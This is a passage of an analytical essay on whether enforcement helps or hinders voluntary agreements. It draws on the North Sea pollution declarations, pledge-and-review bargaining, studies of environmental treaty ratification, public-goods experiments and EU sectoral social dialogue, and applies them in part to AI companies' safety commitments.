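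However, vague wording does not prove that a party feared enforcement. Countries also make vague pledges under the 2015 Paris climate agreement, which has no penalty for missing them. Tørstad and Wiborg's *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges* attributes the ambiguity partly to real uncertainty and partly to strategy.

### Bolder promises around the North Sea

If penalties make negotiators cautious, negotiators should promise more when there are none. Charles Lipson's 1991 article *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* gives several reasons governments like informal agreements, including that they are quick to make, easy to change and need no parliamentary ratification. A 1998 book edited by Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff compared binding and non-binding environmental commitments in practice. Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris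 Climate Change Agreement Matter* cites it as evidence that non-legal instruments can significantly affect behaviour. The commentary also notes that legal force can raise ambition, because a government may promise more if it trusts the others to reciprocate.

One of the best-known cases is the series of conferences on North Sea pollution that began in 1984. Some governments were frustrated with the existing marine treaties, according to *History of the North Sea Conferences* by OSPAR, the body that now administers the treaty on the North-East Atlantic. Those treaties covered a wider area than the North Sea, and progress under them was slow. At the conferences, ministers from the eight countries around the North Sea issued political declarations instead of drafting another treaty.

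Ministers at the 1987 London conference set several dated targets, recorded in OSPAR's *Second International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea* (1987). They aimed to halve inputs of phosphorus and nitrogen to vulnerable areas between 1985 and 1995, and to halve the amount of persistent toxic substances arriving through rivers. They also aimed to stop dumping industrial waste by the end of 1989 and burning waste at sea by the end of 1994. In 1990 they went further, listing 36 hazardous substances for the 50% cut, setting a 70% reduction target for dioxins, cadmium, mercury and lead, and bringing the end of burning at sea forward to 1991.

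By 1993 most of the countries expected to halve their phosphorus inputs, but the ministers acknowledged that they would miss the nitrogen target, mainly because farming had not changed enough. Progress on pesticides was also insufficient. UK Parliament's *North Sea Dumping* (1990) records that Britain planned to end industrial dumping only in 1992, three years after the date in the London declaration. This may not have been a breach, because the declaration exempted waste that a government could show to be harmless. The phosphorus and nitrogen targets had the same wording and neither was legally binding, so something else must explain their different results, such as the difficulty of changing farming.

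Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006), in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, studied the North Sea alongside air pollution and fisheries subsidies. They confirm that governments agree on ambitious goals more easily in non-binding texts, but they attribute this more to flexibility over which countries take part and which sectors the text covers than to avoiding ratification or worries about cost. If they are right, a binding agreement among the same few North Sea countries might have been nearly as ambitious.

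Skjærseth and colleagues attribute much of what followed to combining non-binding and binding instruments. The declarations put pressure on reluctant governments in later negotiations over binding rules. This worked best when the issue was politically prominent and there was reasonable agreement about the risks and remedies. Governments then prepared and negotiated the binding rules more thoroughly, so the rules were more likely to change behaviour, unless negotiators had weakened the targets. Skjærseth (2006), in *Protecting the North-East Atlantic*, adds that the conferences sped up decisions under the regional treaty and in the EU. By 1995 governments had turned several of their political promises into binding international and EU law.

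This overlap makes it hard to say how much the declarations achieved on their own. *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions* compares an EU directive with the Sofia Protocol, a United Nations agreement on nitrogen oxides, and concludes that the protocol's apparent effect on emissions came from EU law covering some of the same countries. The protocol is a treaty, although the article classes it as "soft", so this isn't a direct test of political declarations. But the North Sea countries were also subject to overlapping rules, so it would be easy to credit the declarations with effects that other rules had. Skjærseth and colleagues find that most of their evidence supports the usual view that binding law is better at getting promises carried out. They add that governments can build strict verification and review into non-binding arrangements too.

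### When each party writes its own promise

Ministers at the North Sea conferences negotiated common targets, whereas each country sets its own under the Paris agreement. Harstad (2022), in *A Theory of Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, models the Paris procedure, in which each party proposes only its own contribution and all parties must then accept the whole set of pledges. A party would like to pledge little, but it doesn't know how long the others will tolerate delay, and they might reject the package if its pledge is too small. It therefore gives some weight to their interests. This weight is greater when their tolerance for delay is more uncertain, and smaller when the parties' tolerance tends to change together. The weights differ from one pledge to another, so the result is generally inefficient.

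A simplified example shows how this can affect ambition and membership. Ten firms contribute to shared safety research, and each unit a firm contributes gives every firm a benefit of 1. Contributing *g* units costs a firm *g*²/2, so one unit costs 0.5 and three cost 4.5. A firm outside the agreement contributes 1. Each of the *k* signatories also counts the benefit to the other signatories, weighted by *w*, and so contributes 1 + *w*(*k* − 1).

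In an ordinary negotiation over everyone's contribution at once, *w* is 1. Three signatories contribute 3 each. A firm that left would save 4 in costs and lose 4 in benefits, so it has no reason to leave. If a fourth firm joined, its costs would rise by 7.5 and its benefits by only 6, so it stays out. With *k* signatories, none gains by leaving as long as *w*(*k* − 1) is at most 2. Under pledge-and-review *w* is lower, and when it is 0.2 all ten firms can stay.

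| | Signatories | Each signatory contributes | All ten firms contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | – | 10 |
| Ordinary bargaining (*w* = 1) | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| Pledge-and-review (*w* = 0.2) | 10 | 2.8 | 28 |
| Ordinary bargaining, if all ten stayed | 10 | 10 | 100 |

Modest pledges require little of firms, so more of them join. Here the wider membership more than makes up for the lower ambition, but it would not if *w* were 0.05. All ten firms would still join, but they would contribute only 14.5 in total, less than the three committed signatories and seven outsiders contribute together.

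*Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad, 2023) places the procedure in a larger model that includes investment in technology, and again predicts less ambitious pledges but wider participation. Harstad considers the predictions arguably consistent with the move from the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding emission cuts for a group of richer countries, to the Paris agreement, which nearly every country joined. But the two treaties differ both in how countries set their targets and in whether the targets bind, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of enforceability. The model also doesn't fit the commitments AI companies made in Seoul in 2024. Those companies set their own risk thresholds too, but they didn't need one another's approval, so they lacked the fear of rejection that makes Harstad's parties pledge more than they would choose alone.

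### What an unenforceable concession can cost

A company often, but not always, gives up nothing when it makes a pledge that nobody can enforce. This is especially likely when the wording is vague, nobody reviews the results and the company would have done the same anyway. Winning a pledge under those conditions achieves little.

A voluntary concession can still cost a company money if it becomes the starting point for a law. Suppose a law requiring a safety measure would cost a company 10 million a year, and the company thinks that endorsing the measure in a voluntary text would raise the chance of such a law from 10% to 30%. The endorsement then has an expected cost of 2 million a year, even if the company never acts on it. A rival that already takes the measure might welcome the law, because only its competitors would have to spend more.

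Regular review can also put pressure on parties that break an unenforceable promise. The Carnegie Council commentary calls the non-binding Helsinki Final Act of 1975 one of the most successful human rights instruments. The Act's regular review conferences gave campaigners inside the Soviet bloc a focus for organising and drew international attention to their governments' records.

A company that expects legislators to copy a voluntary text has reason to fight over its wording almost as hard as over a binding one. Non-binding texts might then not be much more ambitious than binding ones. But this doesn't always seem to happen. The North Sea ministers said in 1984 that they wanted binding measures to follow quickly, and in 1987 they still agreed to halve several kinds of pollution, although they were careful to write "of the order of 50%".

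## Whether enforcement keeps members away in treaties and experiments

In theory, penalties deter parties that hope to free-ride and attract those that mainly fear being cheated. Global environmental treaties offer a rough test of which effect is larger, because there are hundreds of them, any country may join, and only some provide for enforcement.

### Ratifications of 211 treaties

Bernauer and colleagues counted how many countries had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols by 2006. (A country ratifies a treaty when it formally accepts it as binding, often after a vote in parliament.) The totals ranged from 1 to 180. The researchers also read each text and recorded, as a yes or no, whether it contained features such as numerical targets or enforcement provisions.

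They analysed the totals with a negative binomial model, a standard method for counts that vary widely. It estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the number of ratifications, after accounting for the treaty's other features, its subject and how long it has been open to members. The 95% ranges below are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Feature of the treaty | Change in ratifications | 95% range |
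|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets | −30% | −49% to −4% |
| Monitoring | +6% | −22% to +43% |
| Enforcement | +6% | −22% to +44% |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | +1% to +65% |
| Assistance to all members | +79% | +21% to +165% |
| Assistance to developing countries | +648% | +362% to +1,111% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | −56% to −3% |

Countries seem to avoid treaties with numerical targets but not those with enforcement. However, the estimated range for enforcement is too wide for the study to rule out a moderate deterrent effect. The result for targets is also less secure because Bernauer and colleagues found only a small, statistically insignificant effect in an earlier draft.

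The very large estimate for developing countries probably overstates what a treaty would gain just by adding an aid fund. Negotiators are most likely to offer such aid when they need nearly every country to join, so that need may explain both the aid and the ratifications. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge this problem but could not correct for it. Still, assistance had a larger effect among the poorest countries, as we would expect if the aid itself matters.

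They also argue that combining targets with enforcement does no extra harm to ratification, because their model predicts many ratifications for treaties that have both. For the Montreal Protocol it predicts 145, and the actual number was 164. But the model multiplies the separate effects together, so it could not show any extra deterrence from the combination. The prediction for Montreal is high mainly because the treaty helps developing countries. Without that provision, the model would predict about 19.

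### Weak clauses and missing treaties

Bernauer and colleagues warn that most of the monitoring and enforcement provisions may be largely nominal. They give the Kyoto Protocol as an example of a treaty with enforcement because it assigns that task to a body that reviews how countries carry out the agreement. That body cannot impose fines. Governments also cannot easily sue each other for breaking a treaty, since international courts generally need the consent of both sides. The climate convention of the 1990s only urges countries to take unresolved disputes to the International Court of Justice.

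Companies differ from countries because a regulator can fine them without their consent. So even if countries don't mind clauses that can't hurt them, we can infer little about how companies would react to a real fine. The result for dispute settlement may be more relevant, since it suggests that some parties value a neutral judge. But the attraction was clearest for treaties that refer disputes to an outside body, and elaborate procedures within the treaty itself had no significant effect either way.

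The data also leave out treaties that failed in negotiation. Suppose governments try to negotiate 20 treaties with strong penalties. Ten collapse because of the penalties, and the other ten attract as many members as ordinary treaties do. A study of ratifications would find no deterrent effect, even though the penalties had prevented half of the agreements. Negotiators may also weaken a text until most countries can accept it. For this reason, Bernauer and colleagues think they probably underestimated the deterrent effect of targets, and perhaps of enforcement too. They also argue that ratifications would not vary so much between treaties if negotiators always did this, which is a fair point but shows only that the weakening is incomplete.

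A count of ratifications can also miss countries that join and later leave. *Not just carrots and sticks*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, describes how Japan left the International Whaling Commission after strong international pressure and resumed commercial whaling. Such exits from environmental treaties are rare, but they may be concentrated where enforcement is strongest.

### A second study that found deterrence

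Two members of the same team, Spilker and Koubi, later reached a different conclusion from much of the same data. Their 2016 paper, *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, covered 162 countries and 220 treaties from 1950 to 2000. They called a treaty "hard" if it had at least two of three features: numerical targets, monitoring and enforcement, and dispute settlement. The odds that a country would ratify a hard treaty in a given year were almost 24% lower than for a soft one.

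The difference could come partly from the coding. Spilker and Koubi list nine well-known treaties as examples and classify five as hard, but they code three of those five as having no enforcement. These three, which include the Law of the Sea convention, count as hard because they have targets and dispute settlement. Countries that seem to avoid hard treaties could therefore be avoiding targets.

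That can't be the full explanation. In the earlier study, the effects of targets and dispute settlement largely cancelled out, and a treaty with both would get only about 10% fewer ratifications than one with neither. Spilker and Koubi also found that ratification was deterred when they required all three features, including enforcement, but their method could not show which feature was responsible.

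The studies also measured different things. Bernauer and colleagues compared final totals, with one observation per treaty. Spilker and Koubi followed each pair of country and treaty year by year until the country ratified, which gave them 538,036 observations. Yearly tracking is better at detecting delay. Suppose each of 180 countries has a 5% chance of ratifying a soft treaty in any year. If the odds are 24% lower for a hard treaty, its yearly chance is about 3.8%. After ten years the soft treaty would have about 72 members and the hard one 58. After fifty years they would have 166 and 155, which is a much smaller proportional gap.

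But most treaties attract members far more slowly than that. If a country had a 1% probability of joining the soft treaty each year, the hard one would still have about 20% fewer members after fifty years. Delay can therefore explain only part of the disagreement. Chance may explain another part, because the earlier study's range of error included a moderate deterrent effect.

Spilker and Koubi also found that a country was more likely to ratify a treaty that many others, especially its neighbours, had already ratified. That fits a desire for assurance better than it fits free-riding, but the evidence is weak because a treaty that requires little would also be widely ratified.

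Part of the reluctance came from domestic politics. The odds of ratification were about a third lower where the constitution required more than a simple majority in parliament. Companies rarely need such a vote to sign a safety commitment.

### Different levels for different members

Gilligan argues that deeper commitments reduce membership only when all members must accept the same level. Suppose three firms would test a product for eight weeks and a fourth for only two. If they need a common standard, admitting the fourth firm means lowering the standard to two weeks, and total testing falls from 24 weeks to 8. If each firm sets its own standard, admitting the fourth raises the total to 26, provided the first three will test for eight weeks even if the fourth does not.

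Spilker and Koubi provide some evidence that flexibility does not fully stop hard treaties from deterring ratification. The deterrent effect remained after they accounted for whether a treaty set different obligations for some countries, such as lower targets for developing ones.

Wider membership can also make an existing agreement less effective. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, studied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which began operating in 1948, and the WTO, which replaced it in 1995. They measured depth by how much more two members traded with each other than they otherwise would have. The GATT raised trade by about 20% with its first ten members, but the effect was no longer statistically significant by the time it had about 60. The WTO's effect fell from about 48% with 98 members to a statistically insignificant level with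 about 148.

Bearce and colleagues blame consensus decision-making, because each new member gained a veto over new rules. Their evidence is stronger for the WTO than for the GATT. When they used another common statistical method, which includes pairs of countries that do not trade, they found that the GATT had no positive effect on trade at any membership size, while the WTO's effect still declined as membership grew.

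The move from the GATT to the WTO also made enforcement much stronger without driving countries away. A country that lost a dispute could block the ruling under the GATT, but under the WTO a ruling stands unless all members agree to reject it. Membership fell briefly in 1995 because some countries ratified late, but it was back to its earlier level by 1997 and continued to grow.

WTO members, however, get trading rights that outsiders lack, and the United States and the European Community used their economic power to push the agreement through. Few industry associations could offer or threaten as much. Members also kept some ability to obstruct enforcement. The United States repeatedly blocked the appointment of appeal judges, and by December 2019 only one was left, too few to hear a case.

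### Choosing a group with sanctions

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems by letting people choose between groups that differ only in whether they have sanctions. The best-known was run by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in 2006. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated it at seven European laboratories and reported the results in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*.

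The original experiment had 84 participants in sets of 12, who played 30 rounds. In each round, every participant chose either the group with sanctions or the one without, and received 20 tokens to keep or put into that group's common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members, whatever they had put in. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend more tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target.

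In the first round, 36.9% of participants chose the group with sanctions, and in the last round 92.9% did. By then, its members were contributing an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earning 51.4, while members of the other group were contributing 3.2 and earning 41.9. In the first round, members of the group with sanctions had earned less than the others despite contributing more, because sanctions were expensive at first.

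The repeat had 1,008 participants, and the main results met all the criteria for success at five of the seven laboratories. The share choosing sanctions in the last round ranged from 64% in Oxford to 97% in Zurich. In Oxford and Warsaw, members of the group with sanctions did not earn significantly more in that round than members of the group without them. The repeat mostly did not find the initial reluctance, since between 53% and 69% of participants at every laboratory chose sanctions from the start. The evidence is therefore stronger for participants' eventual preference for sanctions than for their early dislike of them.

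The experiment was a favorable test of enforcement because participants saw the average contributions and earnings in both groups before each new choice and could move to the more successful group minutes later. A company cannot make that comparison for a safety commitment whose main benefit is preventing a rare accident.

The other feature is that people outside the group that had sanctions got nothing from its common fund. By contrast, when one company's safety work protects the whole industry's reputation, outsiders benefit too.

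### When outsiders can free-ride

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) let outsiders share the benefits of an agreement. The 164 participants played 20 rounds in groups of four, and 88 of them could form binding agreements. Each round, these players received 20 points each and announced whether they were willing to be bound. The willing players then voted, and an agreement passed only if all of them supported it. Its members then had to contribute all 20 points and share a small fee, while outsiders could contribute as much or as little as they liked.

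In one version, each point contributed gave every player 0.4 points, and each player kept 20 if nobody contributed. Three members of an agreement could earn about 23.3 points each, while an outsider who contributed nothing would get 44. A player who cared only about points would accept such an agreement, and a fourth player would stay out, much like the six firms outside the binding agreement in the ten-firm example.

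Most players behaved differently. The table shows how often the willing players went ahead in this version and in one where each point gave everyone 0.65.

| Players willing to be bound | Agreements formed (0.4 version) | Agreements formed (0.65 version) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0% | 28% |
| Two | 3% | 38% |
| Three | 23% | 37% |
| Four | 69% | 91% |

All four players joined 83% of the agreements that formed in the first version and 68% of those in the second. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to fairness, arguing that players would rather give up a profit than let someone else benefit at their expense.

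These refusals also made free-riding less attractive. If players contribute nothing without an agreement, then at the rates in the table, a player in the 0.4 version whose three partners are willing to join would expect about 28 points from joining and about 25.5 from staying out. If the three had always gone ahead without the fourth, the fourth would have had a good reason to stay out.

The option of a binding agreement raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points in the 0.4 version. In the other version they rose only from 12.4 to 14.1, which could be due to chance. Because of the demand for full membership, many groups rejected agreements that would have left every member better off.

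Companies may be less willing than the participants to reject a profitable deal out of fairness. Participants earned an average of €23.90 for a session of about two hours, so they lost very little by refusing a few points. But unlike the participants, companies have a commercial reason to insist on full membership, because a rival outside the agreement can use the money it saves to take their customers.

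### Deposits instead of fines

Members can also enforce an agreement by paying deposits in advance. In the ten-firm example, a firm gains 2.5 by breaking its promise, so losing a deposit of 2.5 would cancel the gain if every breach is discovered. Deposits avoid the need to collect fines from unwilling firms, but someone the members trust must hold the money and decide who gets it back.

Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested refundable deposits in the laboratory. Participants decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit before choosing their contributions. If too few joined, the agreement did not form and all deposits were refunded. If enough joined, members got their deposits back only if they contributed as promised. When the agreement required everyone to join, groups achieved nearly the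 full possible benefit. When it required only some of them, deposits worked far less well and sometimes made outcomes worse.

In *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (2017), the same two researchers found that deposits could help even when they were too small to make cheating unprofitable. The researchers suggest that paying a deposit helps people coordinate, which fits the assurance game, where even a modest penalty can help.

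In experiments by McEvoy (2008), requiring members to pay for enforcement reduced total contributions, partly because an agreement then needed more members to be worth joining. Contributions rose when the agreement required everyone to join.

Another experiment, *When Does Informal Enforcement Work?*, separated two kinds of free-riding: staying out of an agreement, and joining but not complying. Punishing members who broke their promises improved compliance only when participants could also be punished for staying out. Industry associations can usually punish only their own members, so they may need large customers or a government to put pressure on companies outside.

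## Who negotiates in European sectoral social dialogue, and why few texts bind

European employers and unions can ask EU ministers to turn their agreements into law, but they have rarely done so. Such a law also binds companies outside their organisations. Most employers' organisations prefer non-binding texts, and unions can seldom make them accept binding ones.

### How an industry gets a committee

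The current rules come from the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 20 May 1998 on the establishment of Sectoral Dialogue* (1998). Employers' and workers' organisations must jointly request a committee. Each organisation must show that it is representative. It must cover a specific industry at European level and have the capacity to take part. Its national members must come from several countries, be recognised there as social partners and be able to negotiate agreements.

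A committee can seat up to 66 delegates, half from each side, and the Commission pays the expenses of up to 56. *Engagement in European Social Dialogue*, by Bechter, Brandl and Prosser, reports that a committee has to meet at least once a year and that the Commission helps to fund three meetings. The Commission also consults the committees on EU policies that affect their industries, a benefit only members receive.

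The number of committees has risen from 19 in 1999 to 44, according to the European Commission's web page on social dialogue, although Pochet (2024), in *Social Europe*, counts 45. Much of the early growth came from renaming existing bodies. Keller and Weber, in *Sectoral social dialogue at EU level*, list 37 committees at the start of 2010, 27 of which had grown out of older joint committees or informal working groups.

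The 44 committees bring together 65 employers' organisations but only 15 union federations. *Dynamics of European sectoral social dialogue* (Pochet, Peeters and colleagues, 2009) found that UNI-Europa, a federation of service unions, sat on nine committees. Civil aviation alone had five employers' associations, representing airlines, airports and air traffic controllers' employers.

European delegates also need a mandate from their national members to negotiate on a subject. Keller and Weber describe the European federations' authority over those members as close to nonexistent. Some members are general business associations that do not negotiate with unions even at home. A national member can therefore withhold a mandate, and if the talks go ahead anyway, it may later be responsible for carrying out the result.

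The Commission checks representativeness again before it proposes an agreement as law, though not very strictly. The negotiators of a 1995 agreement on parental leave left out UEAPME, the largest European association of small firms. UEAPME challenged the resulting law in court, but the judges let it stand, as Smismans recounts in *The European Social Dialogue in the Shadow of Hierarchy*.

### What a committee can sign

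The Commission classifies the committees' texts by their content and by who has to act on them. The table follows Keller and Weber's version of this classification, leaving out a few minor types. The Council is where ministers from the member states adopt EU laws.

| Type of text | Content | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement for a Council decision | Minimum standards | National governments, monitored by the Commission |
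| Autonomous agreement | Minimum standards | National employers' organisations and unions |
| Framework of action | Shared priorities that serve as benchmarks | The social partners, who report every year |
| Guidelines or code of conduct | Recommended standards or principles | National members, with regular reports |
| Joint opinion | Advice to EU institutions or governments | None of the signatories |

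Only the first type is enforceable by itself. No European federation can fine a national member for ignoring an autonomous agreement, although employers and unions in a country can give the agreement force by writing it into a binding contract. Keller and Weber report that in practice the social partners see little difference between autonomous agreements and the frameworks and guidelines below them in the table.

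A joint opinion is a form of lobbying. Pochet and colleagues explain that employers use it to strengthen requests they have already made to the Commission. Unions gain a hearing from the departments in charge of industrial policy, which they cannot always access.

### The two routes of Article 155

Article 155 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives the social partners two ways to carry out an agreement. The route to law usually works like this:

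1. The Commission consults employers and unions about a possible law on working conditions.
2. If they decide to negotiate instead, the Commission suspends its own plans. They have nine months, which the Commission can extend.
3. If they reach an agreement, both sides ask the Commission to have it made law. One side's request is not enough.
4. The Commission checks that the signatories are representative and have mandates, that the text complies with EU law, including its protections for small firms, and that it suits EU policy.
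5. The Commission sends the text to the Council unchanged. It has undertaken to withdraw the proposal if ministers want to alter it.
6. The Council adopts the agreement as a directive, a law that every member state must write into its own legislation. A state that fails to do so can face penalties in court.

The social partners may also start talks without a consultation, but Smismans, writing in 2008, found it very hard to name a case where such talks led to a directive. Neither the Commission nor the Council had turned down an agreement by then, but the Commission has since refused two.

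On the other route, the European organisations sign an autonomous agreement and ask their national members to carry it out by whatever means are usual in each country. Those members might negotiate a collective agreement, publish joint guidelines or persuade their government to legislate, and they then report back to the European organisations. When the member states created this procedure, they declared that they had no duty to apply such agreements or to change their laws to help carry them out.

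The same text can therefore have very different effects in different countries. According to Keller and Weber, collective agreements covered 99% of employees in Austria and 11% in Lithuania in 2006. An employer that signs an autonomous agreement can't be sure that its foreign rivals will ever have to follow it, whereas a directive applies to them all.

A 2006 agreement on crystalline silica, a dust that damages the lungs, was meant to get around the weakness of national organisations. It relies on individual workplaces instead, according to *European social dialogue as multi-level governance* (Marginson and Keune, 2012). Employers and employees at each site jointly monitor good practice and report to the European signatories. This makes breaches easier to see, but the agreement adds no penalty for them.

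### How many texts bind

Before the 1998 reform, the older committees and working groups produced about 300 texts, none of them legally binding. Pochet and colleagues then counted 295 from 1999 to 2007:

| Type of text | Number |
|---|---|
| Joint opinions, declarations and practical tools | 226 |
| Frameworks of action, guidelines, codes and similar texts | 33 |
| Rules of procedure | 31 |
| Agreements | 5 |

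The common statement that under 2% of the texts are binding counts all five agreements. This overstates the share, because two of the five, on silica and on a licence for train drivers who cross borders, were autonomous. Only three, or about 1% of all texts, became directives.

However, most of the 295 texts, such as letters to the Commission about industrial policy, were never meant as promises, so it makes little sense to ask whether they are enforceable. If we count only the agreements and the 33 texts with some provision for follow-up, three out of 38 (8%) became law. That is still few, but it is a fairer measure of how often the two sides chose legal force when they had committed to do something.

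Keller and Weber list six sectoral agreements that had become law by 2010, but one of them is doubtful. Eurofound's *Commission issues report on EU-level sectoral social dialogue* (2010) lists five directives and does not include the railways' 1998 agreement on working time. A footnote in Keller and Weber's own paper also says that, of the agreements in that round, those in aviation and shipping became a directive. The firm list is therefore:

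| Industry | Subject | Year of directive |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping | Seafarers' working time | 1999 |
| Civil aviation | Aircrew's working time | 2000 |
| Railways | Working conditions on cross-border services | 2005 |
| Shipping | Standards from the Maritime Labour Convention | 2009 |
| Hospitals | Injuries from needles and other sharp instruments | 2010 |

Later counts show many more texts but few more laws. WageIndicator's *ETUI report concludes sectoral social partners join forces in lobbying* (2015) describes a study of 730 texts, in which joint lobbying was far more common than agreements on working conditions, training or safety. Worker-participation.eu's *European Social Dialogue* describes a database that now holds more than 1,000 texts going back to 1978. In 2024 Pochet, using the Commission's figures, reported eight agreements turned into directives and 13 autonomous agreements.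 On these figures, less than 1% of the texts have become law.

The number of "agreements" depends heavily on how the term is defined. *Broadening without intensification* (De Boer, 2005) found 16 sectoral framework agreements by 2002, but some of them only confirmed that the two sides had set up a dialogue.

### Why unions could not insist

Unions hope to negotiate rules, but Marginson and Keune report that employers' organisations tend to treat dialogue as an exchange of views that should not lead to regulation. Pochet argues that European employers never wanted a lasting system of negotiation and took part mainly to weaken the Commission's legislative plans and to get around a European Parliament that was pressing for social laws.

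Employers also had little to gain from most binding texts. If there would be no European rule without an agreement, they could keep their existing practices, and any advantage over competitors in stricter countries, simply by having their organisations refuse to negotiate. Keller and Weber conclude that the dialogue works only on subjects from which both sides benefit, which is why health and safety comes up so often.

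Within one country, a union can strike when employers refuse its demands. Smismans points out that strikes are very hard to organise across Europe, because so many people and countries are involved and national unions may have conflicting interests. The EU treaty also excludes pay, strikes and lockouts from the negotiations. A union federation therefore can't offer lower wage demands in exchange for a binding safety rule, as a national union might.

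Unions did not always agree among themselves either. During the talks that led to the 2002 agreement on telework, some national unions wanted a binding text while others preferred an autonomous one, according to Marginson and Keune. The employers were united in refusing a binding text.

Bechter and colleagues compared 28 committees by how many workers and firms in each industry belonged to unions and employers' organisations. They found that high membership was necessary for a European agreement but not sufficient. This fits the idea that strong organisations make an agreement possible but employers still need a reason to sign.

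Keller and Weber draw a parallel with European works councils, the bodies through which multinational companies inform and consult their staff. When the councils were voluntary, at most a few dozen companies had one. The EU made them a legal right in 1994, and Pochet now puts the number at about a thousand.

### The metalworking employers

If the prospect of binding agreements discourages employers from negotiating, it should affect which industries form committees. Metalworking seems a good example. Its companies make up Europe's largest industrial sector, yet its employers' organisation, CEEMET, entered a formal committee only on 14 January 2010, more than eleven years after the Commission's decision.

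CEEMET had been talking to the European Metalworkers' Federation (EMF) for much of that time. Eurofound dates their informal talks from 2001. They had an informal working group by 2006 and rules of procedure by 2008, according to worker-participation.eu. Marginson and Keune report that the EMF had also begun to coordinate its members' wage bargaining across borders, apparently in part to put indirect pressure on CEEMET to change its position on European dialogue.

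The two organisations' launch statement, *CEEMET and the EMF put their social dialogue on a new footing* (2010), describes ten years of fruitful discussions but gives no reason for the delay. It emphasises that the dialogue is voluntary and must take account of national differences. The possible topics were competitiveness, skills, an ageing workforce, worker mobility, and research and innovation, none of which obviously needs a binding rule. Nine months earlier, CEEMET and nine other employers' federations had issued a joint position that Keller and Weber cite as evidence that employers prefer autonomy.

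The Commission announced that the new social dialogue committee for metallurgy and engineering would allow employers and unions to sign contractual agreements, according to Agence Europe's *New social dialogue committee launched on 14 January in metallurgy, engineering* (2010). But in its first 15 months the committee adopted only two joint opinions and a declaration, according to worker-participation.eu.

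CEEMET may have worried less about any single text than about a permanent forum where unions could keep raising new subjects. A dislike of binding agreements also fits this history, but CEEMET could have joined a committee years earlier and refused to sign any. It was also willing to make some commitments, since Pochet and colleagues list it among the signatories of the 2006 silica agreement, which provided for monitoring at every site and came almost four years before the formal committee began.

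Across industries, the prospect of a binding agreement seems to do little to deter employers' organisations from joining a committee. Every committee can negotiate an agreement that becomes law, yet 44 industries have formed one. This is consistent with the ten-firm example, because joining there meant accepting the obligation. An employers' organisation that joins a committee keeps its veto, so most of the deterrence should appear later, when it decides what to sign.

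### What persuaded some employers to bind themselves

Employers who refuse a negotiated agreement may face a law instead. Suppose an agreement would cost an industry €4 million a year, and a law written by the Commission would cost €10 million. Employers should prefer the agreement if they think the law is more than 40% likely. If they put the chance at only 10%, they should refuse any agreement that costs more than €1 million. A weaker threat of legislation therefore leads to fewer agreements, and to agreements that require less of employers.

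In 1993 the EU adopted a directive that limited most employees to an average of 48 hours a week and gave them at least 11 hours' rest a day and four weeks' paid leave a year. It exempted transport. The Commission later announced that it intended to end the exemption, and employers and unions in several transport industries, including aviation, began to negotiate their own rules.

Three airline associations signed an agreement with the European Transport Workers' Federation and the pilots' European Cockpit Association on 22 March 2000. The Council made the agreement law through a directive that November. The directive limits aircrew to 2,000 working hours a year, including at most 900 hours of flying, and guarantees at least 96 days off. It also gives crews four weeks' paid leave and free health checks.

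Judging by the 1993 rules, the airlines conceded their exemption and accepted an annual limit below the 2,304 hours that 48 weeks of 48 hours would allow. The unions accepted a text without the 48-hour weekly limit or the fixed 11 hours of daily rest. Airlines could therefore schedule longer weeks in busy periods, although the agreement calls for work to be spread as evenly as practicable. How much an airline conceded depends on its earlier schedules, and one whose crews already worked 1,800 hours a year gave up little.

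The directive also covered EU airlines that belonged to none of the three associations, so member airlines did not have to fear that these competitors would undercut them by working crews longer. That may have made the deal more attractive. Smismans, however, considers existing laws or the threat of legislation decisive in both the aviation and the seafarers' agreements.

He traces the railways' 2004 agreement to special treatment for the industry in a revised working-time directive. The employers and unions may also have wanted to prevent undercutting, since the agreement covers staff on trains that cross borders.

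The second shipping agreement started instead from the Maritime Labour Convention, which governments, shipowners and seafarers' unions had negotiated at the International Labour Organization in 2006. The European shipowners and transport workers then agreed on how to bring parts of it into EU law. In countries that were going to apply the convention anyway, shipowners took on few extra obligations, but the agreement added the EU's means of enforcement.

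In 2006, the European Parliament asked for a law to protect hospital staff from infection through needle injuries. Employers and unions reached an agreement in July 2009. Hospitals also had their own interest in preventing these injuries, so we can't tell from this case how much of the agreement was due to the threat of a law and how much to the shared benefit.

Weaker texts follow the same pattern. Of the seven autonomous agreements and frameworks Smismans examined, four followed a Commission consultation or a clear sign that the Commission planned to act. In the agreement on train drivers' licences, the parties openly asked legislators to base a coming directive on their text. Degryse and Pochet (2011), in *Has European sectoral social dialogue improved since the establishment of SSDCs*, also attribute a rise in binding texts, visible only from 2003, to more frequent consultations.

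But these studies mostly start from agreements that succeeded. The Commission planned to end the transport exemptions, but the talks in road transport still failed. In the economy-wide dialogue, the Commission had held more than twenty consultations by 2008, and only three had led to agreements that became law. A threat seems nearly necessary for a binding agreement, but it often fails to produce one.

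### Whether the dialogue moved away from binding agreements

Many accounts describe a steady change from agreements that relied on EU law to autonomous ones. The economy-wide dialogue gives that impression because its agreements on parental leave, part-time work and fixed-term contracts all became directives in the 1990s, and four autonomous agreements followed between 2002 and 2010.

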